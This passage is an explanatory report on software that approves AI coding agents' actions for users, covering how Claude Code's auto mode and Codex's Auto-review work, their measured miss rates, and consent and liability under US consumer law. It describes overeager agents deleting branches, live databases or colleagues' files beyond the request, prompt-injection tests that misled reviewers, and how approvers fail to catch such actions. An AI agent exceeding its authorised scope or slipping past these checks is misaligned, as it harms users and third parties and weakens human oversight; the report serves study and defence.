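# Who Is Responsible When Software Approves an AI Agent's Actions for the User

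## What does it mean for software to grant consent on a user's behalf?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. It can run commands, edit files, send messages or spend money. Two widely used agents for programmers are Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. Both were built around the permission prompt, a request that a person accepts or refuses before the agent acts. In 2026 both companies added an automated approver. This is a separate program, itself an AI model, that accepts or refuses the proposed action in the person's place. Anthropic has since turned its approver on by default, though the user or an administrator can switch it off.

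An approver sometimes lets a harmful action through, which is a wrongful approval. No person reviewed the action before it happened, and the law has not settled who should pay for the harm. The answer depends largely on what the program does when it approves an action.

### Why agents used to ask

A person who asks an agent to tidy up a software project does not specify the commands. The agent's language model proposes a command, the surrounding program runs it and returns the output to the model, and the model proposes the next one. The user learns what is about to happen only if the program stops to show it. Claude Code originally did this before every command and file change.

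Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists mistakes from the company's incident log. Agents deleted branches (parallel versions of a code base) on a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and tried to make changes to a live database. Anthropic attributes these mistakes to overeagerness, where the model goes further than the user intended in order to finish the job. An agent can also misjudge how much an action will affect, or follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or file, an attack known as prompt injection.

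But users tire of frequent prompts and stop reading them or find ways to avoid them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with the word "python". This is close to allowing everything, since a Python script can do almost anything. Prompts also stall long tasks whenever the user is away. Both companies offered the automated approver as a middle course between constant interruption and no checks.

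### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic calls its version auto mode. The approver is a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks each proposed action it receives. Many actions never reach the classifier because they are checked against a fixed order of steps, and the first step that matches an action determines the outcome.

Claude Code first checks the permission rules that the user or an administrator has written into a settings file. A deny rule blocks the action, an allow rule lets it run, and an ask rule prompts the human even in auto mode. Some allow rules, such as the "python" rule, are so broad that they would let the agent run any code, so Claude Code suspends them while a session is in auto mode. Next, it lets the agent read files and edit those in the user's working folder without review, because these actions carry little risk. The exceptions are a few protected locations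 and the first time the agent reads outside that folder. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, mostly shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and anything that uses the network.

The classifier works from a deliberately thin record. In the requests that Claude Code itself sends, the record holds the user's messages, the agent's tool calls other than simple look-ups, and a file of standing instructions for the project. Claude Code strips out the agent's own prose and the results that its tools returned. The prose might contain a persuasive but false justification, such as a remark that the user had already approved the step. Tool results are where an attacker's text would come in. The price is that the classifier cannot check anything that only the results would show. Suppose an agent looks up the jobs running on a server and cancels one that the user never named.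 The classifier has no way to tell whether the agent took that name from the list or made it up, and Anthropic accepts this cost in return for better protection against planted instructions. (In many sessions Anthropic's own servers now carry out the review. If they return no verdict, Claude Code denies the action.)

As Anthropic first described it, the check has two stages. The first is a fast pass that gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. The second runs only if the first flags the action. In it, the model reasons step by step over the same material, comparing the action with the block rules, then the exceptions, and then what the user has authorised. The default block list includes releases to live systems, mass deletion in cloud storage, irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, and deletion of a stateful resource, such as a database, that the agent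 did not create and the user did not name.

Users can clear many of these blocks by telling the agent to go ahead, but they must name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough, because it does not identify the branch whose history the agent would overwrite. Users can also add restrictions in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban, though the program can lose that message when it condenses a long conversation.

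In auto mode, hard denials block certain actions however the user words the request. The main example in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is data exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this anyway must leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Organisations can add their own hard denials.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually keeps working. It receives a reason, in most sessions just the name of the rule, and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to prompting the person. Users cannot change those thresholds. Auto mode resumes once the person approves the prompted action. If a script launched the run, there is nobody to prompt, so the agent skips the blocked action and carries on with the rest.

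This backstop helps when an agent keeps attempting blocked actions, but not when the classifier allows a harmful command on the first attempt. Auto mode also nudges the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions, so the user loses some chances to catch a misunderstanding.

### Codex and Auto-review

Codex starts in a sandbox that limits which files the agent can change and whether it can reach the network. The agent can act within these limits without asking anyone, but it must request approval to go beyond them, for instance to edit a file elsewhere, contact a blocked site or run a command with wider powers. Normally the user decides whether to approve the request. With Auto-review switched on, the decision goes to a reviewer agent, a second Codex agent whose only job is to rule on such requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission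 grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

The reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier. It gets the exact request and a compact transcript of the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls and their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can run read-only checks to fill gaps, though it rarely does. The extra information should help it catch factual mistakes, but also makes it vulnerable to text that an attacker or the agent itself has shaped.

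If the reviewer approves, the action runs. If it refuses, Codex gives the main agent the reasons and tells it not to pursue the same result by a workaround. The agent may continue only by a materially safer route. Otherwise, it must stop and ask the user. Codex aborts the turn (the work that follows one user message) after three refusals in a row or ten within the last fifty reviews.

The user can then select a refused action and approve it for a single retry. The retry goes back through the reviewer, the program that consents on the user's behalf. The reviewer takes the user's approval into account but can still refuse if the policy does not let users override that type of denial.

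Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The remaining 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven, and in three of those seven cases the agent stopped to ask the user. Neither company's approver examines everything the agent does, so an agent can do damage inside the sandbox, or in the user's working folder, without anyone's approval.

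### How the approver became the default

Anthropic dates the first release of auto mode, a research preview, to the week of 23 March 2026. Developers on the Team plan could opt in by starting Claude Code with a special flag and then selecting the mode. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic described it as a mode in which "Claude makes permission decisions on your behalf" and recommended using it in isolated environments. Auto mode reached the Pro plan in May, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026). In early June, Anthropic also let customers who use its models through other companies' cloud services opt in.

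On 7 August Anthropic announced the reversal. From 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode. It argued that people were approving nearly every prompt anyway and that the classifier did better in the company's tests. Enterprise customers, and those who pay for direct access through the API (the interface other software uses to call the model), would still have to opt in "for now", to give administrators time to review the change. On 22 October the company added that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same plans, which extends automatic approval well beyond programmers.

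In Claude Code, Enterprise and API customers are no longer exempt from starting in auto mode. In September, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still listed them as starting in Manual mode, where a person answers the prompts. From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions start in auto mode by default on every plan and through every cloud provider. Anthropic's release notes (2026) show that a later version, 2.1.290, was out by 6 October. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in Manual, as do runs launched by a script or through Anthropic's developer kit. In the other Claude apps, Enterprise customers don't have the new default yet, and Anthropic has promised in its October plan to email their administrators first.

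Claude Code notified users who had never chosen a starting mode about the new default, but did not ask whether they wanted it. In a terminal, the notice appears once, at the top of the first session that starts in auto mode because of the new default. In the code editor VS Code, it is a card that stays on the new-conversation screen until the user dismisses it. Both link to the documentation, which includes a warning that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and does not replace review of sensitive operations. Users who had already set a different default kept it, though Claude Code may ask them once whether they want to switch. The October announcement did not describe what notice individual subscribers would get in the other apps.

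The first time a user starts an interactive session in Anthropic's riskiest setting, which bypasses all permission checks, they must accept responsibility in a dialog for what the agent does without them. If they decline, the program exits. Anthropic describes no such step for auto mode.

Users who know how can easily opt out of auto mode. In a terminal, Shift+Tab switches the running session from auto mode to Manual, and the desktop app has a menu that does the same. To start every session in Manual, a terminal user sets `permissions.defaultMode` to `default` in the settings file. The value has kept its old name, although Manual is no longer the default. Administrators can set a different starting mode for the whole organisation or disable auto mode.

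OpenAI's Auto-review, by contrast, is opt-in. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page, recommends starting with the mode that asks the user. In the ChatGPT desktop app, a user must first enable Auto-review in the settings, which adds it to the permissions menu, and then select it there. Enabling it doesn't change existing chats. TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* found the asking mode switched on by default in the app.

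### Approving an action and agreeing to delegate

"Consent" here can mean approval of an action, which is a yes to a particular step the agent proposes, such as deleting a database or paying a seller. It can also mean consent to delegation, which is the user's agreement that the software may give such approvals for them.

The developer who typed the special flag in March clearly consented to delegation. Claude Code now also adds an option to some prompts that reads "Yes, and switch to auto mode". A user who picks it approves the command on the screen and delegates approval of later ones. A user who starts a session under the new default, sees a line of text at the top and carries on working has not explicitly approved a command or delegated approval. The law may or may not treat that as agreement.

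Even a clear agreement to delegate leaves open which actions it covers. Someone who lets a neighbour sign for parcels has not agreed to let the neighbour sell the house. Both approvers judge scope case by case, by checking what the user has written for authorisation. According to OpenAI (2026), its reviewer can approve even high-risk actions if the user has authorised them sufficiently. Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise a batch deletion.

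An approval by software combines a judgement that the action is safe enough with an interpretation of what the user has already agreed to. The interpretation seems to be less reliable. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its classifier had let through, it found that in most cases the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user's words covered the action. It had mistaken a loosely worded request, or an earlier approval of something similar, for consent.

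The software produces an "allow", and the system proceeds as if the user had pressed the button, but strictly speaking the software does not consent to anything. The user contributes only the instructions they typed and whatever they did, or failed to do, about the setting.

Anthropic reserves some approvals for people. If the maker of an outside tool marks it as requiring user interaction, Claude Code sends the request directly to the user, bypassing the classifier for what the documentation calls "a consent step". This only helps if the maker applies the mark.

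### The parties and two invented cases

Four parties can be involved when a wrongful approval does harm. The vendor is the company that supplies the agent and its approver, and chooses the default setting. The deployer is the business that puts the agent to use, supplies its credentials and sets its limits. The user is the person who gives the agent its task. A third party is anyone else who is harmed. One person may be both deployer and user.

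Control over the approver is also split. Anthropic writes the fixed part of the classifier's instructions, but customers can specify which systems to trust, what to block and what to exempt. OpenAI lets enterprises replace part of the reviewer's policy and lets individual users supply their own.

Courts have several ways to decide which of these parties bear a loss. A party is liable for negligence if it causes harm by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a party is liable for harm even if it took reasonable care. Under comparative fault, courts divide the loss among several parties according to their shares of blame.

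In the first invented case, a freelance developer looks after a client's online shop and runs an agent on its default settings, with the approver on. The developer gives the agent a login to the client's database server and asks it to delete the client's unused test databases. The agent lists the databases, mistakes the live one for an unused test database and issues a command to delete it. The approver receives the developer's request and the command, but not the list. It treats the request as covering the deletion and allows the command without prompting the developer. Lost orders and rebuilding the records cost the client $200,000. The developer is both user and deployer, and the client is a third party who never chose the agent or its settings. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but this developer thought the job involved only test data.

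The second case involves a consumer who asks an agent to look into a long weekend away. The agent uses a web browser with the consumer's payment card saved in it, and the approver is on. Anthropic offers a mode of this kind in its browser agent, in which the agent keeps working, an automatic check blocks actions it finds unsafe, and the agent pauses to ask when needed. Here the agent finds a non-refundable trip for $1,500 and does not pause to ask. The approver allows the purchase, and the consumer, who only wanted to see some options, receives a booking confirmation. There is no deployer in this case, and at first only the consumer loses money. The travel seller has done nothing unusual and expects to keep the payment. If the consumer disputes the charge, the loss may move to the seller or to the bank that issued the card, neither of which had any say in whether the approver was on.

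## How often do approvers and people let a dangerous action through?

Most of the published figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the approvers they tested. Some tests use commands that look dangerous to anyone, while others use actions that are wrong only because the user did not want them. Approvers do much worse on the second kind.

### People and an approver on the same commands

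Anthropic published the most direct comparison in August, in the announcement that made auto mode the default. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured.

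Testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. It allowed only six that a tester had refused. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Approver blocked | Approver allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
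| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers had also approved 110 of the 116 dangerous commands that the approver allowed. Adding their checks to the approver's would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. This matters for proving causation, because a permission prompt would probably not have prevented the harm.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the approver's refusal rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but the announcement does not state whether the dangerous prompt's position was random. If it was not, some of the drop may reflect who was still being tested at that point, since people who click through quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

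The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so the 13.6% probably understates how careful people are with their own live database. The test commands were also easier for the approver to judge than ones that go slightly beyond a vague request, because they were clearly dangerous and had nothing to do with the task.

### What people do with prompts in ordinary use

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts when Anthropic first described auto mode in March, and 97% by August. These rates alone prove little, because most prompts are for routine commands that users should approve. Anthropic contrasts them with the 39% rejection rate for plans, which are outlines of intended changes that the agent can present before it starts editing. Users evidently can object, but rejecting a plan is often just a request for revision, and a plan contains much more to disagree with than a single command.

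Many users have chosen to see fewer prompts. Anthropic reported that in June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written at least one rule that lets shell commands run unprompted. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and for those sessions the realistic alternative to an approver is no review.

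*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the action went through on automatic approval, for example because the user had turned off all prompts. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, such as a script's name but not what the script would do.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who did not (43%). The sample was not representative, and people may misjudge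 their own habits.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that as individual code reviewers gained experience with code submitted by AI agents, they approved more of it and commented less, while approval of human-written code fell over the same period. This pattern suggests fatigue but doesn't prove it, because the agents may have improved in the meantime. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data in which experienced users approved automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. A more favourable reading of this behaviour is that some of them stopped checking each step in order to watch the task as a whole.

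### People whose only job is to review

People do better when reviewing is all they have to do. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests. Each made twelve decisions, half of them on malicious requests. With a conventional prompt that briefly described the action, volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. This fell to 43.3% when the prompt showed the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when it also included the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps. A fourth display presented the same information but connected the relevant steps and stated their combined effect. Volunteers who used it approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests, but the study was too small to establish that this display worked better than the third.

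The better displays took longer to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 seconds with the fourth display. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 needed approval. At 33 seconds each, a person would spend more than six and a half hours on them.

Asking the user also fails when the user approves actions they never requested. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. In another group, a model reviewed the actions first, let eight through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. Participants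 approved 46.1% of those seven.

Participants may have sincerely wanted some of the actions they approved. Yan counted everything outside the assigned task as overreach, and most participants were happy for the assistant to phone the airport and confirm a flight. But 39% of the group with the model reviewer also approved a $25 airport lounge pass that the task did not call for. This resembles the consumer's unwanted trip on a smaller scale, except that these participants saw a prompt.

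Across these studies, people caught between 14% and 76% of the actions they should have stopped. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous prompt while doing other work, whereas Hossain's volunteers knew their task was to judge requests. Anthropic's study is closer to the experience of a developer using an agent all day, but the low figure should not be treated as an estimate for human review in general.

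### The vendors' own tests

The approver did worse in Anthropic's March figures than in its August experiment. The company collected 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the approver, a classifier, let 17% of them through. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. The 17% is valuable because it comes from real events, but with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

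In the same tests, the classifier's fast first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the real overeager actions, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the slower second stage removed most of those false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. Anthropic accepted the additional misses to reduce interruptions.

Anthropic examined real user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

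These percentages cover only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, so neither is a rate for ordinary use. Auto mode was still optional in those months, so the people who chose it may have differed from the rest in skill or in the work they gave the agent. The comparison cannot separate those differences from the effect of the approver.

Anthropic has had outside firms test the approver. In a two-week pilot, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier, and then tested again with attacks Anthropic had not seen. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate on real traffic. The result of a synthetic test depends on how many hard cases its designers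 include, and these designers were looking for weaknesses.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, using 72 attack scenarios run ten times each. No attack succeeded against Claude Code in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against Codex with Auto-review. The difference comes mostly from the agents rather than the approvers. With all permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models on average, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. Auto-review prevented more attacks, since 19.03% succeeded against Codex with full access. OpenAI has since changed Auto-review.

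OpenAI tested Auto-review before deploying it internally. Trębacz and colleagues report that, in a sample of staff use from March 2026, the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests to go beyond the sandbox that users had approved. This figure shows how rarely the reviewer blocks a request that a user would approve, but not how many harmful requests both would accept. The snapshot of 10,000 actions likewise counts 713 approvals but does not report whether any did harm.

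The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, so about one in ten got through. These cases included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. The reviewer denied 99.3% of prompt injections in three attack categories but 90.2% across all categories. OpenAI says most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block.

### When the user never stated the limits

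University researchers who tested the products in late 2026 found much higher miss rates. For *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and a third agent, Qwen Code, 128 maintenance tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Each task had a fixed set of things the agent was allowed to change. When an agent tried to change something else, Claude Code's approver let it through in 13 of 24 cases (54%), Qwen Code's in 28 of 35 (80%) and Codex's in 78 of 84 (93%). The approvers also blocked many permitted actions, and the researchers found no statistically significant evidence that they could tell permitted actions from unpermitted ones.

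In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of work tickets, without saying whose. The agent proposes to delete a colleague's files and the approver agrees. The benchmark counts this as a miss because its answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files. In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that the agent broke appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. A person with the same information would have had to guess or ask. Yang and colleagues did not test whether people would have done better.

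They then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could touch, and resubmitted the same actions. Misses fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and 20% to 26% for Codex, and permitted actions got through more often. When the agents redid the tasks with these instructions, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. A stronger reviewing model helped much less. Misses did not fall for Codex or Qwen Code, and they fell for Claude Code only because the stronger model refused to give verdicts, and the program treats a refusal as a block.

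Clear instructions did not remove every error. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as medium risk and probably not authorised by the user, but still approved 16 of them, mostly on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible. Verdicts also varied between runs. Claude Code's approver missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three runs under the original requests.

Other errors happened because the approver could not see what the agent's searches had returned, as with the developer's lost database. In a version of the test that used several models, Yang and colleagues found that reviewers with explicit rules missed 60% of wrongful job cancellations without the search results and 4% with them. By contrast, Anthropic had reported that its own classifier did worse on overeager actions when it could read tool results and the agent's prose. Both findings may be true,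 because the extra information in the university test reduced misses overall only when the user's limits were explicit.

The university figures are not everyday miss rates either. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, though users do write vague requests. The counts for Claude Code were small, and the test used the classifier that Claude Code itself calls, although Anthropic's servers now review many sessions. Many of the actions would have done only modest harm.

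### Why a low miss rate can still mean many harms

Suppose a vendor's approver reviews 10 million actions a day and 1,000 of them are dangerous (both numbers are invented). Human reviewers as inattentive as those in the tester study would let 864 of the dangerous actions through each day. The approver would prevent most of that harm, but at the study's 11% miss rate it would still let through 110 a day, or about 40,000 a year. At a 17% miss rate, it would let through about 62,000 a year.

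A developer whose agent sends 200 actions a day to the approver would experience a wrongful approval only about once every fifteen months. It would look like bad luck to that user, but the vendor can predict roughly how many will occur across all its users.

The vendor could make the approver block more dangerous actions, but it would then block more harmless ones too. If it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, as Anthropic's does, this approver would already stop 40,000 of them a day, about 45 for every dangerous action it catches.

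The comparison with people also assumes that the agent does the same amount of work either way. An agent that does not have to wait for answers can do more, and so can make more mistakes. Based on the tester figures, dangerous actions would have to increase almost eightfold before the approver let through more than the testers did. They would have to a little more than double before it let through more than reviewers as careful as the best group in Hossain and colleagues' study.

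Neither vendor promises that its approver will catch everything. Anthropic wrote in August that auto mode "does not eliminate risk", and OpenAI states in its documentation that Auto-review "is not a deterministic security guarantee". Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's own tests, attackers misled the reviewer into approving commands. In March, Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully, many of whom now get it by default.

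## Does leaving a default switched on count as consent?

Many people who use Claude Code have delegated their approvals without choosing to. They opened the program after the August change, saw a line of text about auto mode and kept working. If that counts as consent to delegation, a vendor can argue that the user accepted the risk of a wrongful approval.

No US or EU statute specifies whether leaving an automated approver switched on counts as consent. The closest rules cover unexpected charges and personal data, and they generally don't treat inaction as agreement. But those rules target defaults that cost people money or reduce their privacy, whereas Anthropic argues that its default makes users safer.

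### Why defaults stick

The best-known evidence on defaults comes from organ donation. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) compared European countries with different consent rules. In countries where people had to sign up as donors, between 4% and 28% had done so. Seven countries presumed consent unless people objected, and at least 98% of people counted as consenting in all of them except Sweden, where 86% did.

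Countries differ in more than their defaults, so Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment with 161 people. When participants had to opt in, 42% agreed to be organ donors. When they had to opt out, 82% stayed donors. A third group had to choose with no default, and 79% agreed.

The third group lets us estimate what inaction meant in the other two. Under the opt-out rule, doing nothing roughly matched what people would have chosen. Under the opt-in rule, 58% ended up as non-donors, although only 21% refused when they had to choose. Nearly two-thirds of those non-donors would probably have said yes if someone had made them decide.

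Which of these situations auto mode resembles depends on how many users pick it when they have to choose, a figure Anthropic's August announcement does not give. The announcement reports that 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on shell commands, so a majority might well choose auto mode. Even so, that would not show that any particular user had agreed to it.

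*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with about 74,000 participants. On average, defaults shifted choices by 0.68 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, though it varied widely. Defaults had more influence on consumer choices, and when people took them as a recommendation. Users are likely to take a new safety setting that way, since the vendor knows the product far better than they do. Someone who keeps the setting for that reason is trusting the vendor's judgement and may know little about what they have delegated.

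One remedy is to require vendors to start users in a mode that asks for their approval. In *When Nudges Fail* (2013), the law professor Lauren Willis gives reasons to doubt that this would work. In 2010 US regulators barred banks from charging overdraft fees on cash-machine withdrawals and one-off card purchases unless the customer opted in. The banks wanted the fees, so they campaigned for customers to opt in, and the customers who overdrew most were especially likely to agree. Willis concludes that customers tend to keep a default if the firm favours it and to switch away from it otherwise.

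Anthropic could easily move users out of Manual mode, since some of the permission prompts that interrupt them already offer the switch. The company also has a commercial reason to encourage it. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes).

### Unfairness and deception in US law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), a practice is deceptive if it involves a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. "Material" means likely to affect what the consumer does.

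A practice meets the three-part test for unfairness if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The test does not mention consent, but consent usually matters under the second part, because people cannot avoid a charge they don't know is coming.

### The in-app purchase cases

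Apple's App Store offered children's games that sold virtual items for 99 cents to $99.99 each. After a parent entered a password to approve a purchase, the child could buy anything else for the next 15 minutes without it. The FTC alleged that Apple did not tell parents about this window. Often the password screen did not explain that entering the password would complete a purchase. Apple received at least tens of thousands of complaints, including one from a parent whose daughter had spent $2,600 in "Tap Pet Hotel".

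Apple settled with the FTC in January 2014, agreeing to refund at least $32.5 million and to obtain "express, informed consent" before billing for in-app charges. The settlement still let Apple obtain consent to future charges in advance, as long as consumers could withdraw it at any time. The FTC therefore accepted a form of delegation, provided that people knew about it and could end it.

The FTC majority treated Apple's failure to disclose the window as the unfair practice. WSGR Data Advisor's *Apple Agrees to Refund at Least $32.5 Million to Settle FTC Complaint* (2014) points out that neither Apple's intentions nor the fixes it had begun in 2011 made a difference. Google, whose window lasted 30 minutes, settled a similar complaint later that year for at least $19 million.

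Amazon went to court instead. It had launched in-app purchases in 2011 without requiring a password, and in March 2012 it began asking for one on charges of $20 or more. Later, entering a password often authorised purchases for the next hour, according to Kelley Drye's *Federal Court Finds Amazon Liable for Kids’ In-App Purchases*. Amazon tightened the rules again in 2013 and 2014, but the law firm Davis+Gilbert (2017) notes that customers with first-generation Kindle devices could still make purchases of $1 or less without a password.

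In April 2016 a federal judge in Seattle ruled that Amazon's billing was unfair. According to ABA Journal's *Judge says Amazon must refund parents for in-app purchases made by children*, the ruling covered all in-app charges made "without express, informed authorization". Amazon argued that it gave refunds, but the judge held that the time customers spent pursuing them was itself an injury. He also found that Amazon could ask for consent and still keep the benefits of easy purchasing.

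Proskauer's *FTC Prevails in Action Against Amazon for Unlawfully Billing Parents* (2016) reports that the judge refused to order Amazon to change its future conduct. But he later ordered refunds, and more than $70 million in charges were potentially eligible. Both sides dropped their appeals in 2017.

Epic Games agreed to a larger settlement in December 2022. The FTC alleged that the confusing button layout in Epic's game Fortnite led players to buy items by accident, for instance while trying to wake the game from sleep mode or preview an item. Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds for this and for letting children buy items without their parents' consent. It also paid a $275 million penalty under the US children's privacy law.

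The Epic case also concerned a default that cost players nothing. Fortnite matched children and teenagers with strangers and left voice and text chat on. The FTC alleged that these defaults were themselves unfair because they exposed young players to harassment and threats. Epic added a way to turn voice chat off, but the FTC said it was hard to find. The settlement required Epic to keep both kinds of chat off by default for children and teenagers.

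Apple and Epic settled, so no court ruled on the claims against them. Amazon's is the only one of these cases in which a court ruled on whether the practice was unfair.

Congress has also regulated sales in which silence counts as acceptance, such as a free trial that becomes a paid subscription. A 2010 statute requires online sellers that use this method to disclose the terms clearly, obtain express informed consent before charging, and offer a simple way to stop the charges. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had broken this law, partly by enrolling people in Prime without their consent.

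### How closely an approver resembles Apple's window

The consumer whose agent booked a $1,500 trip has a complaint much like the Apple parents'. They asked for one thing, and the setting let through a purchase they never saw. Their position is worse in one respect, because a user who never touched the setting did nothing to turn the approver on, and it is on at the start of every new session. An Apple parent at least typed in a password, and the window closed after 15 minutes.

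But nobody checked the child's purchases during Apple's window, whereas an approver checks the actions that reach it. Auto mode is closer to leaving the child with a babysitter who has been told to refuse anything reckless. Many parents would prefer that to typing a password each time, but they would still expect to be told about the arrangement.

Apple and Amazon also billed their own customers and kept part of each payment, while a vendor whose agent books a trip on someone else's website does neither. This difference is not a complete defence, because Section 5 does not require the company to profit from the injury. Epic, for example, earned nothing directly from harassment over voice chat. But the FTC would have to show that the vendor's default caused the loss, even though the agent's mistake and the user's loose instructions also contributed. The lost database resembles the precedents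 even less, because it involves no unauthorised charge.

### Ferguson's remarks on AI as a tool

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has rejected the idea that an AI system can take the blame. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan quotes him in *A view from DC*, an opinion column for a privacy professionals' association. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that Ferguson also objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools".

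Ferguson was mainly discussing security incidents, such as an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Reuters reported in BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that he suggested developers who instruct agents in security tests should be liable if the tests lead to hacks. The report also quotes an unnamed FTC official as saying the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI labs over dangers to consumers.

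On Ferguson's view, a vendor could not defend itself by saying that the approver had consented, because the approver is also a tool, and some person or company must answer for how it was set up. His remark does not identify which person or company. In the case of the lost database, the developer set the task and Anthropic chose the default, but nobody told either program to delete the live database.

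Ferguson also seems somewhat cautious about suing vendors. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He argued that the agency should not penalise a company merely because others might misuse its product. The FTC set aside the order against Rytr in December 2025, when he was chairman.

A default-on approver is a different case because the harm can occur when the user follows the vendor's settings. Ferguson's comments are also a statement of enforcement policy with no legal force. He wants to rely on existing law before asking for new powers.

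### What counts as consent in the EU

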